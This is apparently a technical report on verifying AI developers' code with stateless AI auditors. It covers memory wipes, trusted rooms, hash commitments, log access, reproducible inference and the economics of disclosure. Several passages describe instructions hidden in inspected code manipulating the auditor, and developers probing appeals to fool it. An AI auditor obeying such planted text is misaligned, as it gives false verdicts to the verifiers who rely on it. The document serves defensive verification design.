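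The company therefore split the memory into chunks with a smaller graph for each. The chunks can be only so small, because γ shrinks with the graph. Amodo assumed that a question and its answer take at most 1 millisecond to travel between the challenger and the machine. In that time, a cheater could compute

*q* = 40,900,000 × 0.001 = 40,900 hashes

In this construction γ must be a power of two, and the smallest one above 40,900 is 65,536. The wipe was much faster with chunks of this size for the ordinary memory and somewhat smaller ones for the GPU.

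The table uses Amodo's corrected figures. Its first published figures did not account for part of the requirement that every stored label be hard to recompute. A GB200 tray is one server unit from an NVIDIA GB200 rack.

| Result | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1,900 MB of 2 GB of memory wiped, plus an attached drive | Measured | A Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobby computer |
| 40.9 million hashes a second | Measured | One 32-core server processor |
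| 1 TB written in about 1 hour 35 minutes | Measured | One solid-state drive |
| 43 minutes to wipe a GB200 tray's volatile memory | Extrapolated | Speeds on Amodo's own server, scaled to the tray's memory |
| Over 24 hours to wipe 15 TB of drives in a GB200 system | Extrapolated | The speed of the single drive |
| Less than 1 GiB left unwiped | Goal | A planned minimal version of Linux |

The drive's maker advertised a speed of 4,000 MB per second. The speed fell sharply after about 12 GiB, and the average over the whole terabyte was 160 MiB per second. Writing to several drives at once might greatly shorten the 24 hours, but Amodo had not yet tested this. It also had not published how long the questions take.

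Amodo estimated how much storage it could not wipe in one device. Multiplying that estimate up to a full rack gives more than 100 TB. A claim has circulated online that the experiments left this much unwiped, but Amodo never wiped a rack. Most of this storage is spare flash memory inside solid-state drives, which a computer cannot normally address. A host could hide data there only by reprogramming the drives' controllers, which a state could probably do. The hoped-for 1 GiB is a separate figure, for the memory that the operating system and drivers occupy during the wipe.

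An auditor built for stateless runs has no drives, so it avoids the 24-hour wait and the spare flash. It still has small chips that store firmware, the software that starts the machine and runs its components. These chips keep their contents without power, and many can hold 400 KB.

The time limit leaves little margin, because a host whose hardware computed this hash about 1.6 times as fast as Amodo's processor could rebuild a missing label before the deadline. A larger margin would take fairly little extra hashing, since the number of hashes per stored label grows only with the square of log₂ γ. Raising γ from 2¹⁶ to 2²⁰ would require about 56% more hashing and protect against a cheater 25 times as fast as Amodo's processor.

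### When the developer asks the questions

Amodo designed the wipe to help a verifier check the inspected party's own cluster. A cheater might be hiding a training run there, and training needs a lot of memory. Less than 1% of a 140 GB weights file would fit in 1 GiB.

In the running case, the inspected developer is the challenger, and the auditor's machine must prove it is empty. The secret is now only 400 KB, so 1 GiB could hold about 2,700 copies. A wipe that met Amodo's goal would show that the machine no longer held the 33 GB KV cache, but the host could still have the code itself. On the Raspberry Pi, up to 100 MB of memory was left unwiped, enough for 250 copies.

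Some memory has to be left unwiped because the wiping program itself takes up space. Gil-Pons and colleagues found that the code for one hash function took up 24.7 KB on a device where their test erased only 2 KB. Wiping the memory in two halves would not solve this, because a dishonest program could move the secret into whichever half was not being wiped.

The developer could instead check what the leftover memory contains. Most of it should be the operating system and drivers from an image that the developer has already examined. The developer therefore knows what nearly every byte should be and could include those locations in its random questions. Only data that changes while the program runs, such as counters and temporary results, would remain unchecked. This would probably shrink the hiding place greatly, but Amodo's experiments did not test it on a GPU server, where the drivers are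 large and complicated.

A small secret also requires many more questions. 400 KB is about three millionths of 130 GiB of memory. To reduce a cheater's chance of passing to one in a thousand, the developer would have to ask about 2.4 million questions, which would take 40 minutes at 1 millisecond each. A 1,000-character note describing the secret method is 400 times smaller, so the same check would take about 11 days.

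The mathematical proof has a gap as well. The calculation above applies to a cheater that may compress or combine labels however it likes but never guesses when it computes a hash or answers a question. For a cheater without this restriction, Bursuc and colleagues can prove less. If each label has *w* bits, their proof counts it as only

*w* − log₂ *m* − log₂ *q*

bits. With Amodo's figures, this is 256 − 16 − 15.3, or about 225 bits out of 256. The proof therefore sets no limit on a cheater that hides less than about 12% of the memory, or 16 GiB out of 130. This is a weakness in the proof rather than a known attack, and longer labels would reduce it, but a developer worried about 400 KB would want something better.

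### Sending random data instead

For a single auditor, the older method of sending random data works better. Amodo rejected it because a whole rack needs about 500 TB, which would take two to three hours to send over a 400-gigabit link. But the eight H200 GPUs that could run a large auditor have 1,128 GB of memory in total, which the same link could fill in about 23 seconds. Even at a tenth of that speed, the transfer would take less than four minutes.

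The developer could then ask for all the data back instead of sampling it. A machine that had kept a 1,000-character note in the same memory would have lost at least 8,000 bits of the random data and would have to guess them, with a 1 in 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ chance of success. This works however fast the host's processors are, because the host can't recompute the random data. The developer doesn't need to store a terabyte of it, since it can generate the data from a short secret key and regenerate it to check the answers.

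But the machine must get no outside help during the test. Amodo's 1-millisecond limit would still leave time for a server in the next rack to help. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, by Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that fetching data from a neighbouring server's memory takes 1 to 2 microseconds, compared with about 0.1 for local memory. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a challenger on the network can tell the two apart. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) present a related timing test for whether data is in a GPU's own memory in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, but they call their measurements heuristic indicators rather than proofs. When there is only one auditor to check, the developer can prevent outside help by unplugging every cable except its own.

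The developer also has to know how much memory the machine has. If the host has secretly installed an extra chip, the machine can fill all the declared memory correctly and still keep the code in the extra chip. Someone therefore has to open the machine and check its parts against an agreed list, though a state could disguise a memory chip as another part.

These protocols show that the device's memory is full of new data, but a forensic laboratory might look for physical traces of the old data in the chips. Bursuc and colleagues and Gil-Pons and colleagues both distinguish the protocols from tools that erase data irreversibly, and neither group claims that they can defeat such a laboratory. For volatile memory, the parties can reduce this risk by leaving the machine without power for a while afterwards.

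The protocols' original purpose suggests that the developer could also use them to wipe the machine before the inspection. This would remove any hidden copying program from the memory, and the parties could then load the signed image. The developer would have some evidence of what the machine is running without relying on AMD or Intel, although malicious firmware would survive the wipe.

### Copies made before the wipe

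Suppose a host copies the developer's code to another building at noon and an honest host does not. Both wipe their machines at one o'clock and leave no residue. The two machines now contain exactly the same data, so no test of them can show the developer which host was honest.

The developer therefore needs to control every way data can leave the machine from the moment the code arrives until the wipe ends. Data can leave over network cables, and a compromised machine can also send it by radio, through its power line or by sound. A guard has to watch for people who carry away components. If the host controls the building, the developer has to trust the host for all of this.

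### Information barriers in nuclear inspections

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem for decades. An inspector may want to confirm that a container holds a real warhead, which can be done by measuring its radiation. But detailed measurements also reveal the warhead's design, which its owner must keep secret. A device called an information barrier takes the measurements, analyses them in private and shows the inspector only whether the object passed.

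Cankaya describes two examples, CIVET and TRIS. CIVET runs jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides can inspect. TRIS uses custom hardware for one particular comparison of a simplified radiation measurement. Like the auditor, each gives a much narrower answer than the data it analyses.

The difficulty was getting both countries to trust the electronics. If the owner built the device, it might always show "pass", and if the inspector built it, it might secretly record the measurements. Building it together does not fully solve the problem, because either side could have tampered with a chip before it arrived. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip just by changing how it distributes impurities in the silicon. This leaves the circuit layout unchanged, so even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal it.

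Cankaya writes that three decades of research produced no mutually trusted electronics more complex than extremely simple chips. He quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system. An AI auditor is a much harder case because it needs processors with billions of transistors and its task is too broad to build into a simple circuit.

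### An auditor inside the developer's building

Cankaya concludes that rival states should stop trying to build a complex chip that both can trust. In his design, each side brings a computer it trusts, and all the computers stay in the inspected party's facility. In the running case, the developer's code would never leave the building, even in encrypted form.

1. The parties install at least three small clusters, one trusted by the developer, one by the verifier and one by a third party. The clusters use different hardware, software and suppliers, and have no connection to any outside network except the links described below.
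2. The verifier's questions arrive through a data diode, a link that carries signals in only one direction. Optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre, send the same questions and the same files to every cluster.
3. Each cluster reaches its own verdict, and nothing leaves unless the verdicts agree.
4. The verdict passes through a device that the developer controls. It converts the light into an electrical signal and back again, and it can change the timing, which removes messages hidden in either. The verifier's cluster receives a copy of the result to confirm that the developer has not altered the verdict.

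The splitters and diodes are the analogue parts that both sides have to trust. A simple splitter is two glass fibres melted together, so an inspector can examine it under a microscope. Either side can also pull one out without warning and take it to a laboratory.

The clusters have to produce identical verdicts. This is difficult because different processors may add numbers in a different order and round them differently, and a tiny difference can change the next word a language model writes. Cankaya would record the order of the original arithmetic and have every machine reproduce it. If a comparison still fails, the verifier gets no verdict but may learn something from the failure. A malicious cluster could fail on purpose to send one bit of the developer's secret, so the parties would have to agree on how many failures to allow before they investigate.

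Under this arrangement, the developer has to prevent data from leaving the room rather than prove that every copy is gone. While the verifier's cluster stays in the developer's building, it can safely keep logs, the KV cache, the auditor's notes and crash dumps, because the developer already has the code. The developer also has to keep failed components, since a broken memory module or drive may still hold the code.

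Preventing leaks is still difficult, because the verifier's cluster reads the code in plain text and may contain a hidden transmitter. Cankaya thinks hidden signals from a whole data centre can realistically be limited to less than a few kilobits per second, but that eliminating them is much harder. At one kilobit per second, stealing a model with a trillion one-byte weights would take about 250 years. The 400 KB of training code would take 53 minutes, and a 1,000-character description of the method would take 8 seconds.

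Cankaya acknowledges that even a leak of a few bits can matter in the auditing environment. But the environment might fill only three server racks, which guards can watch much more closely than a whole data centre. The room can also have shielding that would be too expensive for thousands of machines.

The developer controls the building, so it might be able to secretly modify the verifier's cluster and make it confirm a false answer. This risk remains even though Cankaya's design does not depend on an attestation key that the developer could steal. Both sides therefore have to secure the room with cameras, sensors and possibly guards of different nationalities.

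Separate rooms for each developer would also give attackers more places to attack. A shared site would be easier to protect, but developers would have to send their code there, and each would want proof that the machines were empty before a rival's inspection began. The residue of up to 1 GiB would then matter again.

Nobody has built the complete environment. Cankaya presents the design as a working draft and asks specialists to find its mistakes. The open problems he lists include how to install the machines securely and how to supply them with power. Power is a problem because a power line can carry hidden signals out of the room.

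### What happens to the machines afterwards

If the verifier takes its cluster home after the inspection, the developer loses the main benefit of keeping it in the building. The cluster may still have the code in its memory, in a firmware chip or in a component that nobody declared. A wipe would remove most of the data, but the developer would again have to worry about the last few hundred kilobytes.

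Leaving the cluster with the developer solves this and lets the parties reuse it. But the developer could study it between inspections and learn how to deceive it. If the auditor model's weights are secret, its owner would not want a rival to have unlimited time with a machine that contains them. The parties could keep the room permanently locked and guarded, though this may be expensive if they inspect only once a year.

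They could also destroy the machines while both sides watch. Destruction gets rid of the firmware chips, the spare flash, any undeclared memory and any data the wipe left behind, without anyone having to find them first. It also protects the verifier's secrets. On an AI server, the parties would have to destroy both the GPUs, which have built-in memory, and the removable memory modules. A server with eight GPUs costs a few hundred thousand dollars, so replacing three servers might cost around a million. That is a lot for a routine inspection but only about a thousandth of the value of a method worth $1 billion.

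The shredded pieces have to be too small to contain an intact chip from which someone could recover data, and the developer has to be sure that the shredded machine is the one that read its code. Shredding does not remove copies that left the room earlier, so the guards and the shielding are still necessary. It also destroys the only machines an investigator could examine if one side later disputed the verdict.

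## Can an inspection leave evidence for a dispute without leaving the secrets?

If the auditor answers "false" and the host then wipes or shreds its machines, the developer faces an accusation that nobody can check. The auditor may have found a real violation, misread a harmless file or followed an instruction hidden in the code. The verdict is consistent with all three, and a stateless run destroys the material that would show which one happened.

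### Who needs a record

An accused developer needs a record to defend itself. In Rowstron's tests, the system reported that the project bpftime contained insecure custom cryptography. Gemini CLI, the coding agent used as a check, found no such code and reported that the project used a standard library correctly. Either program could be wrong, but a developer that received only the verdict "false" would not know which files to defend.

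A verifier worries instead that a hidden comment persuaded the auditor to answer "true". Keeping records would let the verifier check again years later with better tools. Cankaya argues in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* that this makes cheating harder, because a cheater has to guess what future software will fail to detect.

Researchers also need records to measure how often the auditor errs. Gemini CLI disagreed with 11 of the auditing system's 105 answers, or with the reasons for them, and Rowstron could look into these cases because the code was public. If an auditor errs in a fraction *p* of cases, researchers who check *n* randomly chosen verdicts find at least one error with probability

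1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If the auditor's error rate were 1%, the chance of at least one error in 300 verdicts would be about 95%, so 300 verdicts without an error would be good evidence that the true rate is below 1%. But researchers can check a verdict only if the developer can still produce the exact files that the auditor read.

### Hash commitments and salt

A hash commitment binds the developer to a particular file without revealing it in advance. Before the inspection, the developer computes the file's SHA-256 hash and gives it to the verifier. If a dispute arises, the developer shows the file to an arbiter, who checks that its hash matches. The developer can't substitute another file, because nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash.

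Anyone can use the hash to test a guess about the file, even though nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file. Suppose the file contains the settings for a training run, and the verifier can guess all of it except one number, which has 1,000 plausible values. The verifier can write out all 1,000 versions, hash each one and look for a match. Hashing them all takes about 24 millionths of a second at the rate Amodo measured on a server processor, 40.9 million hashes a second.

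A salt prevents this. The developer picks a long random string *r*, joins it to the file *x* and commits to

*c* = *H*(*r* ‖ *x*)

where *H* is the hash function and ‖ means "joined to". With a 256-bit salt, the verifier would have to try 1,000 × 2²⁵⁶ combinations. The developer reveals the salt only when it opens the commitment. Each file needs its own salt, since opening one file would otherwise expose the salt that protects the rest.

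Rowstron's design hashes each file without a salt, so a verifier that had the list of hashes could test guesses about every file. It could also see whether two developers had an identical file, because the hashes would match. The developer sends the list to the auditor and not to the verifier, so this weakness matters only if the list leaks or comes out in a dispute.

### A chain of questions and answers

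A commitment to the files fixes what the auditor could have read. To show what it did read, Rowstron adds a transcript chain. The chain starts with a hash of two items, the hash of the file list and the ticket *T* that the developer signs before the session:

*H*₀ = *H*(*H*_files ‖ *T*)

Each time the auditor makes a request *q*ᵢ, such as reading a file, and receives a reply *a*ᵢ, both sides compute a new link:

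*H*ᵢ = *H*(*H*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *q*ᵢ ‖ *a*ᵢ)

If someone later alters the third reply, the third link and every link after it change. Both sides sign the latest link with each message, so they notice at once if their versions differ. When the auditor reaches a verdict, the developer signs the last link and the verdict, and the auditor issues a certificate to the verifier. A developer that dislikes the verdict could refuse to sign, so an agreement would have to define what a refusal means.

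At the end of the session, the auditor writes a log of every question, request and reply, and of the reasons for its decisions. It encrypts this log, which Rowstron calls the private proof, with the developer's public key. The developer and the verifier both receive a copy, but only the developer can open it. The developer could use it in court to show how the auditor reached its conclusion.

The private proof works less well against a developer that cheated. If the developer hid an instruction in its code, the log contains the proof, but the developer decides whether anyone sees it. Rowstron expects the signed evidence to be a permanent threat to a cheater, which is reasonable where a court can order the developer to open the log. Between rival states, the agreement would have to treat refusing to open the log as a violation. The verifier can also ask the auditor whether the files contain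 hidden instructions, but if any exist, they may already have manipulated the auditor's model.

Opening the log may also reveal too much, because an arbiter checking one early exchange against the last link needs every later exchange as well. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the exchanges in pairs, then hashing those results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains. For Rowstron's longest audit, with 888 requests, the developer could prove what one exchange contained by revealing that exchange and 10 hashes. The exchanges need salts too, or the arbiter could use the revealed hashes to test guesses about neighbouring exchanges.

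*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) recommends such a tree for a public log that lets people add entries but not secretly change old ones. It also requires a timestamp issued by a trusted authority before any complaint. Without the timestamp, two parties who would both benefit from a different history could sign a new one after the dispute began.

### Who can open the log

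The developer and the verifier can divide control over the records in several ways. The table compares three.

| Arrangement | Who holds readable records | Who can refuse to open them | What one stolen key exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verifier holds only hashes (Cankaya) | The inspected party | The inspected party, but it then fails the check | No records; a stolen signing key could help a thief forge hashes |
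| The auditor encrypts the log to the inspected party (Rowstron) | The inspected party | The inspected party | Every log encrypted to that key, for anyone with a copy, including the verifier |
| The log is readable only inside the sealed auditor (*Auditor in a box*) | Nobody | Whoever holds the machine or the encrypted files; either side, if the question is outside the signed plan | Every log encrypted to that auditor, for whoever stores the files |

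Cankaya designed the first arrangement for records of what a data centre computes. Devices on the network cables hash the traffic and send only signed hashes to the verifier, while the inspected party stores the traffic itself. The verifier later picks hashes at random, and the inspected party must supply the matching data to the guarded auditing room. If the data is missing or has the wrong hash, the inspected party fails outright.

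This suits the running case because the developer already has the code. But a damaged disk produces the same failure as a deliberately destroyed record. Suppose one record in 1,000 hides a violation and always fails, while one honest record in 100 fails because of a technical fault. Only about one failure in 11 would then come from cheating. Cankaya wants the parties to test for typical false alarms and agree on stages of investigation beforehand. A reader commenting on *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* objects that no procedure can get around a high false-alarm rate, whoever runs it. For 400 KB of code, at least, the developer can keep several copies, so it would have little excuse for losing them all.

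Rowstron proposes that the verifier also hold an encrypted copy of the log. The developer then can't claim that the log was lost, though it can still claim to have lost the key. But the developer has to leave its encrypted code with the party it most distrusts, and a thief or a future quantum computer might decrypt it. A salted hash of the log would give the verifier nearly the same evidence without that risk.

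Both arrangements let the developer read the auditor's reasoning, which could help it prepare for the next inspection. *Auditor in a box*, an essay that accompanies the prototype for signed plans, describes a scheme that would prevent this. The essay calls it "ZDR-lite" and proposes it for AI companies that want to monitor customers for misuse without being able to read their conversations. In an inspection, it would work as follows:

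1. The developer and the verifier sign a plan that lists which questions anyone may ask about the log.
2. The auditor's TEE creates a key pair and publishes the public key. The chip seals the private key so that only the same software on the same chip can recover it after a restart.
3. The auditor encrypts its log with the public key, and the host stores the result.
4. In a dispute, the host loads the encrypted log into the TEE with a question. The software checks the question against the plan, reads the log and releases only an answer in the agreed form.

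*Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, a workshop paper on the same approach, requires both parties to sign again before anyone can widen the list of questions.

The essay acknowledges that this is no longer zero retention, since the logs exist and could leak. The scheme also keeps keys that the TEE would erase in a stateless run, so someone who breaks the TEE could get every inspection in the archive instead of just one. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes several flaws that undermined the privacy of a commercial system of this kind. Meta has fixed them, but the auditors warn that any input the hardware does not measure can become a weakness.

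Tying the key to one chip and one program also creates practical problems. If the chip fails or the parties shred the machine, the records are lost. If engineers fix a security flaw in the software, the repaired version has a different measurement and cannot recover the old key. The parties would have to keep the flawed version for old disputes or let it pass the key to the repaired version, which both sides would need to approve.

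### Appeals

*Auditor in a box* also proposes an appeals process that runs inside the TEE, based on the idea that a wrongly accused party can usually point to something that clears it. Suppose a comment left over from an old experiment mentions a figure above a limit on computation, and the auditor wrongly answers that the developer's code exceeds the limit. The developer could make a minimal change to the files, in this case deleting the comment, and show that the accusation disappears. Or it could propose another question, such as "Does any program use this figure?", and have the auditor answer it under instructions that both sides have signed.

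Deleting a real violation would also make the accusation disappear, so somebody has to judge whether a change is harmless. The developer could keep trying small changes until one fools the auditor. To discourage this, the essay adds a public record of every appeal, including failed ones. A dishonest developer's long series of rejected attempts would then stand out from an honest developer's occasional successful correction.

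The record can leak information too. After a successful appeal, the model inside the TEE writes a summary of a few words, such as "Corrected a misspelled name". Five words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can carry 5 × log₂ 10,000 ≈ 66 bits, almost as much as the 80 bits allowed in a whole session of 40 questions. If the model instead chose from a fixed list of 16 reasons, this would fall to 4 bits.

The essay is too optimistic in claiming that such a process can resolve basically any dispute. The evidence that clears the developer may be the secret method itself. If the code looks illegal only to someone who does not know about the method, the natural follow-up question would describe the method to the verifier, who has to sign the question. The developer could refer to a place in the files instead ("Do lines 40 to 60 of file 7 explain the difference?"), though this tells the verifier where to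 look next time. The process also does not correct a wrong "true", because the developer has no reason to appeal.

### Running the audit again

The parties may not need a transcript if they can recreate the run. The developer keeps its files and salts, the verifier keeps the hashes, and both have the published software and the auditor's weights. In a dispute, they rerun the same auditor on the same files and observe its reasoning. If the second run matches the first exactly, the same reasoning led to the original verdict.

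Language models often give different answers to the same input, partly because the software usually deliberately picks each token with some randomness. The parties can reproduce these choices by recording the seed, the number that starts the random number generator. Rounding differences are harder to control, and they could make the clusters in the auditing room produce different results. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Adding 1 to 256 twice therefore gives 256, but adding the two 1s first and then 256 gives 258.

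The order of additions often changes because a server processes several customers' requests in one batch. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, drawing on work by Thinking Machines Lab, that the same request can give different results depending on which others share its batch. The company wrote GPU programs that avoid this. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the programs produced 1,000 identical runs of an 8-billion-parameter model but reduced speed by about 61.5%. With that slowdown, Rowstron's longest audit would take about 3 hours 40 minutes instead of 85 minutes.

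Commercial providers have good reason to object to such a slowdown. *LLM-42* (2026) found that one request for reproducible output could cut the speed of a whole batch by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) reports a faster method, with throughput 15% to 324% higher than that of the approach Thinking Machines Lab introduced. Giving the auditor its own machine can avoid most of the problem, because no other customer's request can then join the batch.

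The rest of the software still has to behave the same way each time. *Vosti* (2026) points out that a server may split a long prompt into different pieces, or reuse part of a KV cache in one run and recompute it in another. Cankaya lists what the parties should record: the chip model, the exact weights, how the work was divided among chips, the software versions and the batch size at each step. An auditor that searches the files must also get the same search results in the same order.

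These records may make it possible to repeat the run after the original machine has been shredded. Cankaya's *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) describes software that exactly imitates a GPU's arithmetic, using a 4 GB table of results for one mathematical function. The software is a proof of concept, tested on a model with 4 billion parameters and not yet built for speed. With matching chips and software, *ReplayAudit* (2026) repeated selected stretches of fine-tuning on larger models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and got identical results.

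Exact repetition also reduces what the parties have to keep, because they can check a second run against a 32-byte hash of the first. If the numbers are only close, the hashes will be completely different, and someone must keep the original numbers to measure how close they are. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a scheme for checking commercial providers, stores up to about 1 KB per token for later audits. An auditor that wrote 100,000 tokens of reasoning would leave up to about 100 MB, from which a rival might work out what the auditor had written about the code.

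An exact repeat will reproduce the auditor's mistakes too. To find out whether the verdict was right, the parties have to change something. They could remove a suspicious comment and see whether the verdict changes, or give the files to a different model. They could also run the same auditor 20 times with different seeds. If the original verdict was "false" and 19 of these runs answer "true", the original was probably an accident. None of these tests needs exact arithmetic, so they would work even if the parties could not reproduce the original run. But removing the comment and changing the seeds are tests of the original model, so the parties could not run them if a commercial provider had since withdrawn it.

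Each repeat inspection sends the code to the auditor again, so it needs the same protection as the first. The developer also has to keep its old files and salts for as long as the verifier may reopen the case. An agreement could limit that period to, for example, five years. After that, the developer can destroy the salts. If the auditor kept no copy of them, the verifier can no longer use its hashes even to test guesses.

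## How reliable must deletion be before a party admits the inspector?

None of the designs so far reduces the chance of retention to zero. Forged attestation, leftover memory and hidden copies all remain possible, so the developer has to decide whether the agreement is worth the risk. Economists have studied a similar decision, in which an inventor must choose whether to show an idea to someone who could steal it.

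### Arrow's disclosure paradox

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow described a problem with selling information. Buyers can't tell what an idea is worth until they see it, but once they've seen it, they have it and don't need to pay. Inventors who expect this keep their ideas to themselves, and sales that would have benefited both sides never happen.

An inspection has the same difficulty. The verifier can't tell whether the developer's code respects the agreement unless a person or a machine reads the code, and after that the developer can't take the knowledge back. In return for access, the developer expects an agreement that also restrains its rivals, rather than payment for its method.

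The developer could try to prove selected facts about the code cryptographically, without showing the code itself. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the weakness of this approach with a buyer who receives proof that a product can lift 10,000 pounds while using little petrol, expects a forklift, and gets an elephant. Similarly, a verifier that asks only for proofs about violations it has thought of could miss others, which is a good reason to want an auditor that reads everything.

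### A sale inside a TEE

Stephenson and colleagues propose that the buyer and the seller each send an AI agent into a TEE, where the agents can examine the invention and bargain over it. In their model, the invention has a value ω between 0 and 1 that only the seller knows. The seller can earn α₀ω from it without the buyer, where α₀ is at most 1. Without a TEE, the buyer could take whatever the seller disclosed and pay nothing, so the seller discloses nothing.

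Inside the TEE, the seller's agent shows the invention to the buyer's agent. If they agree on a price, the TEE releases the invention and the payment together. If either agent walks away, the TEE deletes the session. The agents split the gain from the deal equally, which gives the seller a share of the value equal to

θ = (1 + α₀) / 2

For example, if the invention is worth 0.8 and the seller could earn half of that alone, then θ is 0.75 and the price is 0.6. The seller earns 0.2 more than it would have alone, and the buyer also gains 0.2.

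The TEE protects only secrets up to a certain value, Φ. Stephenson and colleagues suppose that several TEE providers each hold an encrypted share of the invention, and that any *k* of them could combine their shares to steal it. If somebody detects such a group with probability *p*ₖ, and each member then pays a penalty *C*, theft doesn't pay as long as

(1 − *p*ₖ) × ω/*k* ≤ *p*ₖ × *C*

The highest value that satisfies this is

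Φ = *k* × *p*ₖ × *C* / (1 − *p*ₖ)

A seller whose invention is worth less than Φ discloses all of it. Otherwise, the seller discloses only a part worth Φ.

In their rough estimate, any three of five cloud providers can steal the secret, and the chance of detecting them is 1 − 0.995⁹, or about 4.4%. If caught, each provider would lose $7.5 billion, its share of the estimated value of the whole TEE business. This gives a Φ of about $1 billion, the value assumed earlier for the developer's method. The exponent is 9 because they assume large conspiracies are much easier to spot. If the three breaches were detected independently, the exponent would be 3 and Φ would fall to about $340 million.

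Disclosing only part of the secret can help an inventor, but it doesn't help much in an inspection, because a verifier that sees only the less valuable half of the code can't rule out a violation in the other half. A developer whose method is worth more than Φ would have to refuse the inspection, accept the extra risk, or negotiate a rule the verifier can check without reading the method.

Stephenson and colleagues also allow for agents that make mistakes. If the buyer's agent offers too little, the seller's agent refuses, and a budget limits how much the buyer can overpay. In their main example, with very large pricing errors, half of the deals fail, but the buyer still gains on average if θ is below 6/11. By the formula for θ, this means the seller could earn on its own less than about 9% of the invention's value, so the result applies only to sellers with poor alternatives to a deal. With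 smaller errors, the scheme tolerates sellers with better alternatives.

These are mistakes about the price or the amount disclosed. A developer worries more that the TEE will fail to delete the session, and a budget does not limit the loss from that failure.

### When forgetting pays

Game theorists usually assume perfect recall, meaning that players remember everything they have seen and done. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) studies what changes if a player can take an imaginary pill that erases chosen memories. After taking it, the player can no longer tell apart some situations that they could before. The player remembers taking the pill, and the other players see them take it.

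In one version of Arrow's paradox, a spy offers the KGB a list of names, and the KGB pays a trusted intermediary before reading it. If the KGB likes the list, the spy gets the money. If not, the KGB gets its money back only after taking a pill that makes it forget the list. Whether the KGB forgets the list therefore depends on what it learned from reading it.

Another of their examples shows why a player might want to forget even when nobody demands it. A shop sells the same customer one item on each of two days. The customer values the item the same on both days, and the shop knows only that this value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

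A shop that remembers who bought on the first day charges 0.3 that day. On the second day, it charges 0.6 to customers who bought and 0.3 to those who didn't. Customers expect this, so only those who value the item at 0.6 or more buy on the first day. A shop that forgets its customers overnight charges 0.5 on both days.

| Value to the customer | Share of customers | Paid over two days if the shop remembers | Paid if it forgets |
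|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 20% | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 10% | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Above 0.6 | 40% | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Average | | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The shop earns more by forgetting because customers no longer have to hide how much they want the item. Similarly, a verifier whose auditor really deletes what it sees could expect developers to open more of their files.

However, a shop that only pretended to forget would earn even more. It could charge 0.5 on the first day, then offer the item for 0.25 to everyone who hadn't bought it. A quarter of all customers would accept, raising the average to 0.5625. A customer who saw the lower price would have reason to suspect the shop, but the developer would get no warning, because a rival can use a stolen method in a closed laboratory.

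Schlegel and Sun's results therefore depend on players being able to see that another player has forgotten something, which is the hardest thing to show about an auditor. They acknowledge that software agents could keep hidden copies, and they rely on trusted execution environments (TEEs) to prevent this.

### What forgetting costs the auditor

An agent that forgets may also do its job worse. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, give an example in which an agent faces the same choice up to three times, to continue or to stop, and can't tell how often it has faced it before. It earns 10 if it stops the third time, 1 if it never stops, and nothing if it stops earlier. An agent with a memory would earn 10. A forgetful agent that continues with probability *c* earns on average

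10*c*²(1 − *c*) + *c*³

The forgetful agent does best by choosing at random, with *c* = 20/27, which earns about 1.83. Always continuing earns 1 and always stopping earns 0. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (2026) uses the term "perfect-recall refinement" for a version of such a problem in which the player remembers. Here, remembering would increase the agent's earnings by about 8.2.

A stateless auditor has a similar problem if it can't read all of the developer's code in one visit. If it started each visit from the same state with the same random seed, it would select the same files every time, and the developer could hide a violation in the others. It therefore needs a new seed for each visit. Even then, if it reads a random 10% of the files each time, it has a 35% chance of missing any particular file in ten visits. An auditor that remembered which files it had read could read every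 file in those ten visits.

Tewolde and colleagues also built test problems in which an agent searches for suitable candidates, such as blood donors, and must forget everyone unsuitable, so it may check the same person twice. Finding the best strategy for such problems is hard in general, and a commercial solver finished only 28% of their 61 test problems. A family of faster methods usually found strategies at least as good as those from the other methods tested, but couldn't guarantee that they were the best possible. Engineers could probably plan a forgetful auditor's visits reasonably well, but it would still need more visits than one that remembers.

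### A threshold for admission

States have often refused inspections because of what inspectors might learn. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that, for an arms control agreement to be possible, monitoring must reveal enough to make cheating unattractive without giving the monitoring side too great a military advantage. If no level of monitoring meets both conditions, the states make no agreement, even if both would have preferred one.

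By one account, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the Gulf War because it feared the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, the most successful arms limits covered only large warships, which states could count through espionage without admitting inspectors.

An article in War on the Rocks applies Coe and Vaynman's warning to AI verification. An auditor that reliably deleted what it read could examine more material without passing more of it to the verifier, which would make it easier to check compliance while protecting the inspected party's secrets.

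A simple rule with invented numbers shows how reliable the deletion would have to be. Let *p* be the probability that somebody retains the developer's method and a rival uses it, *L* the developer's loss if that happens, and *B* the benefit of the whole agreement to the developer. The developer should admit the inspector if

*p* × *L* < *B*

With a loss of 1,000 and a benefit of 20, *p* has to stay below 2%. A 0.1% chance per inspection sounds comfortably lower, but over 50 independent inspections it grows to

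1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

The expected loss is then about 49, more than twice the benefit. The developer could agree to at most 20 such inspections or insist on a risk below about 0.04% for each of the 50 inspections.

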